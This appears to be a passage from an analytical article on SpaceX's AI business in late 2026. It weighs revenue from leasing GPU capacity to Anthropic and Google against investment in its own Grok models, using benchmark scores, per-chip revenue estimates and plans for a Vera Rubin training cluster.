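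Revenue per GPU is a useful test for products already on sale but a poor one for research, because a chip earns nothing during a training run, however valuable the finished model might be. If engineers have to justify their use of GPUs every week by that measure, they have a reason to avoid projects that would take a year to bring in revenue.

### Where Grok stood in late 2026

Musk's "can't compete" message came in a month when Grok was doing well in independent tests. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, and customers' use of it soon tripled, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Grok 4.6 followed in August and scored 61 on a combined index of AI abilities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That tied it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, behind only two Anthropic models, which scored 63 and 62.

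SpaceX also priced Grok 4.6 at least 60% below the comparable Anthropic and OpenAI models, charging $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On a test of long office tasks, Grok 4.6 took about half as many steps as Claude Opus 5 but scored lower.

Grok had lost its lead over other developers by October 27, when Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 was sixth with 50 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The best Grok model therefore scored 50 or less. Grok's ranking could have fallen without the model getting worse, because Artificial Analysis had just replaced several of its tests and made private questions a larger part of the index, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released new models since August.

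Sales are a bigger problem for SpaceX than test scores. Revenue from AI products and infrastructure, which includes Grok, Cursor and the leases but not all of X's revenue, was $7.02 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界. Customer B and Reflection account for about $5.5 billion of that, which leaves about $1.5 billion for Google's lease, Grok, Cursor and anything else in the category. Google's lease accounts for an estimated $1.1 billion, so the rest brought in about $0.4 billion. The whole category brought in $0.36 billion a year earlier, before the leases and Cursor.

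Grok's users evidently pay little on average. About 117 million people used its features each month in early 2026, or 21% of the 550 million on SpaceX's AI and social platforms, according to Tunguz. If all of the $0.4 billion had come from those 117 million people, each would have paid about $1.25 a month.

Musk has more hope for Grok Bot, an assistant that companies can use as a virtual employee. He told analysts in October that he had never seen a product grow so fast and that it might eventually use most of SpaceX's computing power. He gave no user or revenue figures in his opening remarks. SpaceX was then testing Grok Bot with selected companies and planned a wide business launch within weeks.

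SpaceX also expected to release Grok 5 by the end of 2026. Musk said in August that it would learn from all the data SpaceX had produced over about 25 years, and that this would make Grok "by far the best engineer." SpaceX's rivals don't have that data. But it is most relevant to aerospace and hardware, and Anthropic's strongest business is software.

### How many chips SpaceX keeps

SpaceX has not published how it divides its chips, but its power capacity allows an estimate. Colossus 1 uses 300 megawatts for about 220,000 GPUs. At that ratio, the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had at the end of June would power about a million GPUs, which roughly matches Musk's statement that the company had added more than a million AI chips. Anthropic rented 325,000 of them, so SpaceX kept about 700,000.

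Based on that chip count, Grok, Cursor and the rest of their category earned about $200 a month per chip in the third quarter, and at most about $750. Anthropic's June price was $3,846 and Google's is $8,364. The comparison is harsh on SpaceX's own products because many of the chips it kept were training models, serving X or not yet in use. Newer chips also draw more power, so SpaceX may have had fewer than 700,000, which would raise the revenue per chip. But even with half as many chips, that revenue would be far below the lease prices.

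SpaceX probably has enough chips for its own work. The known leases, including the unnamed one from December, would use about 0.7 to 1.5 gigawatts at the same ratio. Musk expected SpaceX to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts at the end of the year, which would leave 1.0 to 2.3 for its own use, compared with about 0.96 in June. It could have less than 1.0 left if tenants mostly rent newer chips. Still, SpaceX seems to have been building fast enough to rent out far more capacity without reducing Grok's.

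SpaceX also aims to finish a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units, Nvidia's next generation, by the end of June 2027. Musk said it should help Grok become possibly the best model, or at least a very competitive one. The cluster would have slightly more chips than SpaceX had promised to Anthropic and Google combined by mid-June 2026, and its chips would be much faster.

The cluster is consistent with Musk's estimate that training Grok will take about 10% of SpaceX's computing power, or 1.3 gigawatts by the end of 2027. That is about 3 kilowatts for each of the 440,000 units, roughly twice what a chip at Colossus 1 uses, which is plausible for a newer, more powerful chip. Since 1.3 gigawatts is more than SpaceX's entire AI capacity in March 2026, Grok could get more computing power even if its share shrinks.

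At Google's price per chip, the cluster could bring in about $44 billion a year in rent if SpaceX found tenants for all of it. Musk's guess of $30 to $50 of annual income per watt gives $39 billion to $65 billion. Grok and Cursor were earning at most $6 billion a year at their third-quarter pace.

### Retreat, later attempt or supplier

The cuts and the renamed chat could mean that SpaceX is giving up on competing with Anthropic and OpenAI. Spending on AI research fell by $0.2 billion in the quarter when the leases began, and SpaceX has since broken up at least one large product team. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) quotes Cory Johnson, chief market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, as saying that SpaceX has capacity to rent out because Grok has not impressed. He thought the rent was good for SpaceX in the short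 run but that renting was a weaker business in the long run.

But the projects SpaceX cut were mostly side products, and it moved some of their engineers to Grok's core models. In June, after signing both leases, it also agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor. That purchase and its plans for the world's largest training cluster make it unlikely that SpaceX is giving up on its own models. The chat name may have been a taunt to make engineers work harder, since Musk used it only briefly.

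The leases could instead fund a later attempt by SpaceX to catch up with its own models. The short exit clause is consistent with this, since Musk says SpaceX asked for it in case it needed the chips back. But the rent covers only part of the cost of the expansion, and the investors and lenders who fund most of it may want the new capacity to go to tenants who pay now.

SpaceX may also have found a business that makes money whichever AI developer leads. Morningstar argued that if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage over competitors, Anthropic "would be the last company renting the servers that train it." Morningstar analyst Nicolas Owens thinks renting out the servers may earn SpaceX more in the short term than running its own AI products on them, IT之家 reported. SpaceX's plan to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas would suit the rental business and a larger Grok equally well.

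Anthropic accounts for most of SpaceX's income from renting out chips, so for now SpaceX profits mainly if Anthropic does well and remains short of chips. A supplier with no stake in which AI company leads would need customers whose fortunes differ. It would also sell to OpenAI, which Musk doesn't expect SpaceX to do.

| Explanation | Evidence in 2027 that would support it |
|---|---|
| Retreat from the race | SpaceX rents out the new training cluster, releases new Grok models less often, or accepts longer periods in which it cannot take chips back |
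| Funding a later attempt | Grok gets the cluster on time and keeps it even when tenants offer high rents; SpaceX ends a lease to use the chips itself |
| A supplier to whoever leads | SpaceX signs several more large tenants, and its rent holds up when one of them loses customers |

The evidence in early December best fits a company that earns its money as a supplier of computing power while still investing heavily in Grok. A retreat from its own AI models is the weakest explanation, because SpaceX is planning more computing power for Grok. But the 440,000-unit cluster is only a plan, and SpaceX will be strongly tempted to rent it out. If Grok 5 disappoints, SpaceX will have to decide whether trying again is worth giving up as much as $44 billion a year in rent.

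That choice also matters to shareholders. Ehsan suggested that if the AI business gets its best income from leases, investors might value it like a company that rents out computing power. When SpaceX sold its shares in June, it gave a much larger estimate of the market for AI products than for infrastructure.

### What the leases do for Claude and Gemini

The leases gave SpaceX's competitors computing power sooner than they could have built it themselves. Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1 within a month, whereas building a new data center a third of its size usually takes about two years. Google got chips for Gemini Enterprise before its own new capacity was ready.

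Some customers who gained access to Claude or Gemini might otherwise have chosen Grok. Any Grok sales that SpaceX loses this way are part of the opportunity cost of leasing. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute spending, capacity that costs $3.1 billion a month would support about $5.3 billion in monthly sales. SpaceX would have to lose more than half of that amount in Grok sales before the loss exceeded the rent.

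Grok is too small to lose that much now. If SpaceX had refused the lease, many of the customers would have gone to OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic would have found some of the chips elsewhere. SpaceX may lose more later, if businesses build their work around Claude in 2026 and don't want to switch when a better Grok appears.

The extra capacity helps AI customers because Claude and Gemini can serve more people with fewer limits. But customers could lose if the leases also lead SpaceX to neglect Grok. In August, Grok 4.6 was close to the best models at less than half their price, and a rival like that makes it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to charge more. If Grok fell behind, fewer developers would compete to build the best models, and those remaining would control more of the world's AI chips, including some that SpaceX bought to compete with them.

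SpaceX would also become more dependent on its tenants. In June it told the SEC that it could use the chips Anthropic rents for its own models if the lease ended. That option is worth much less if Grok has too few paying customers to use that capacity. SpaceX will be able to get its chips back within months, but rebuilding a research team and winning customers would take much longer.
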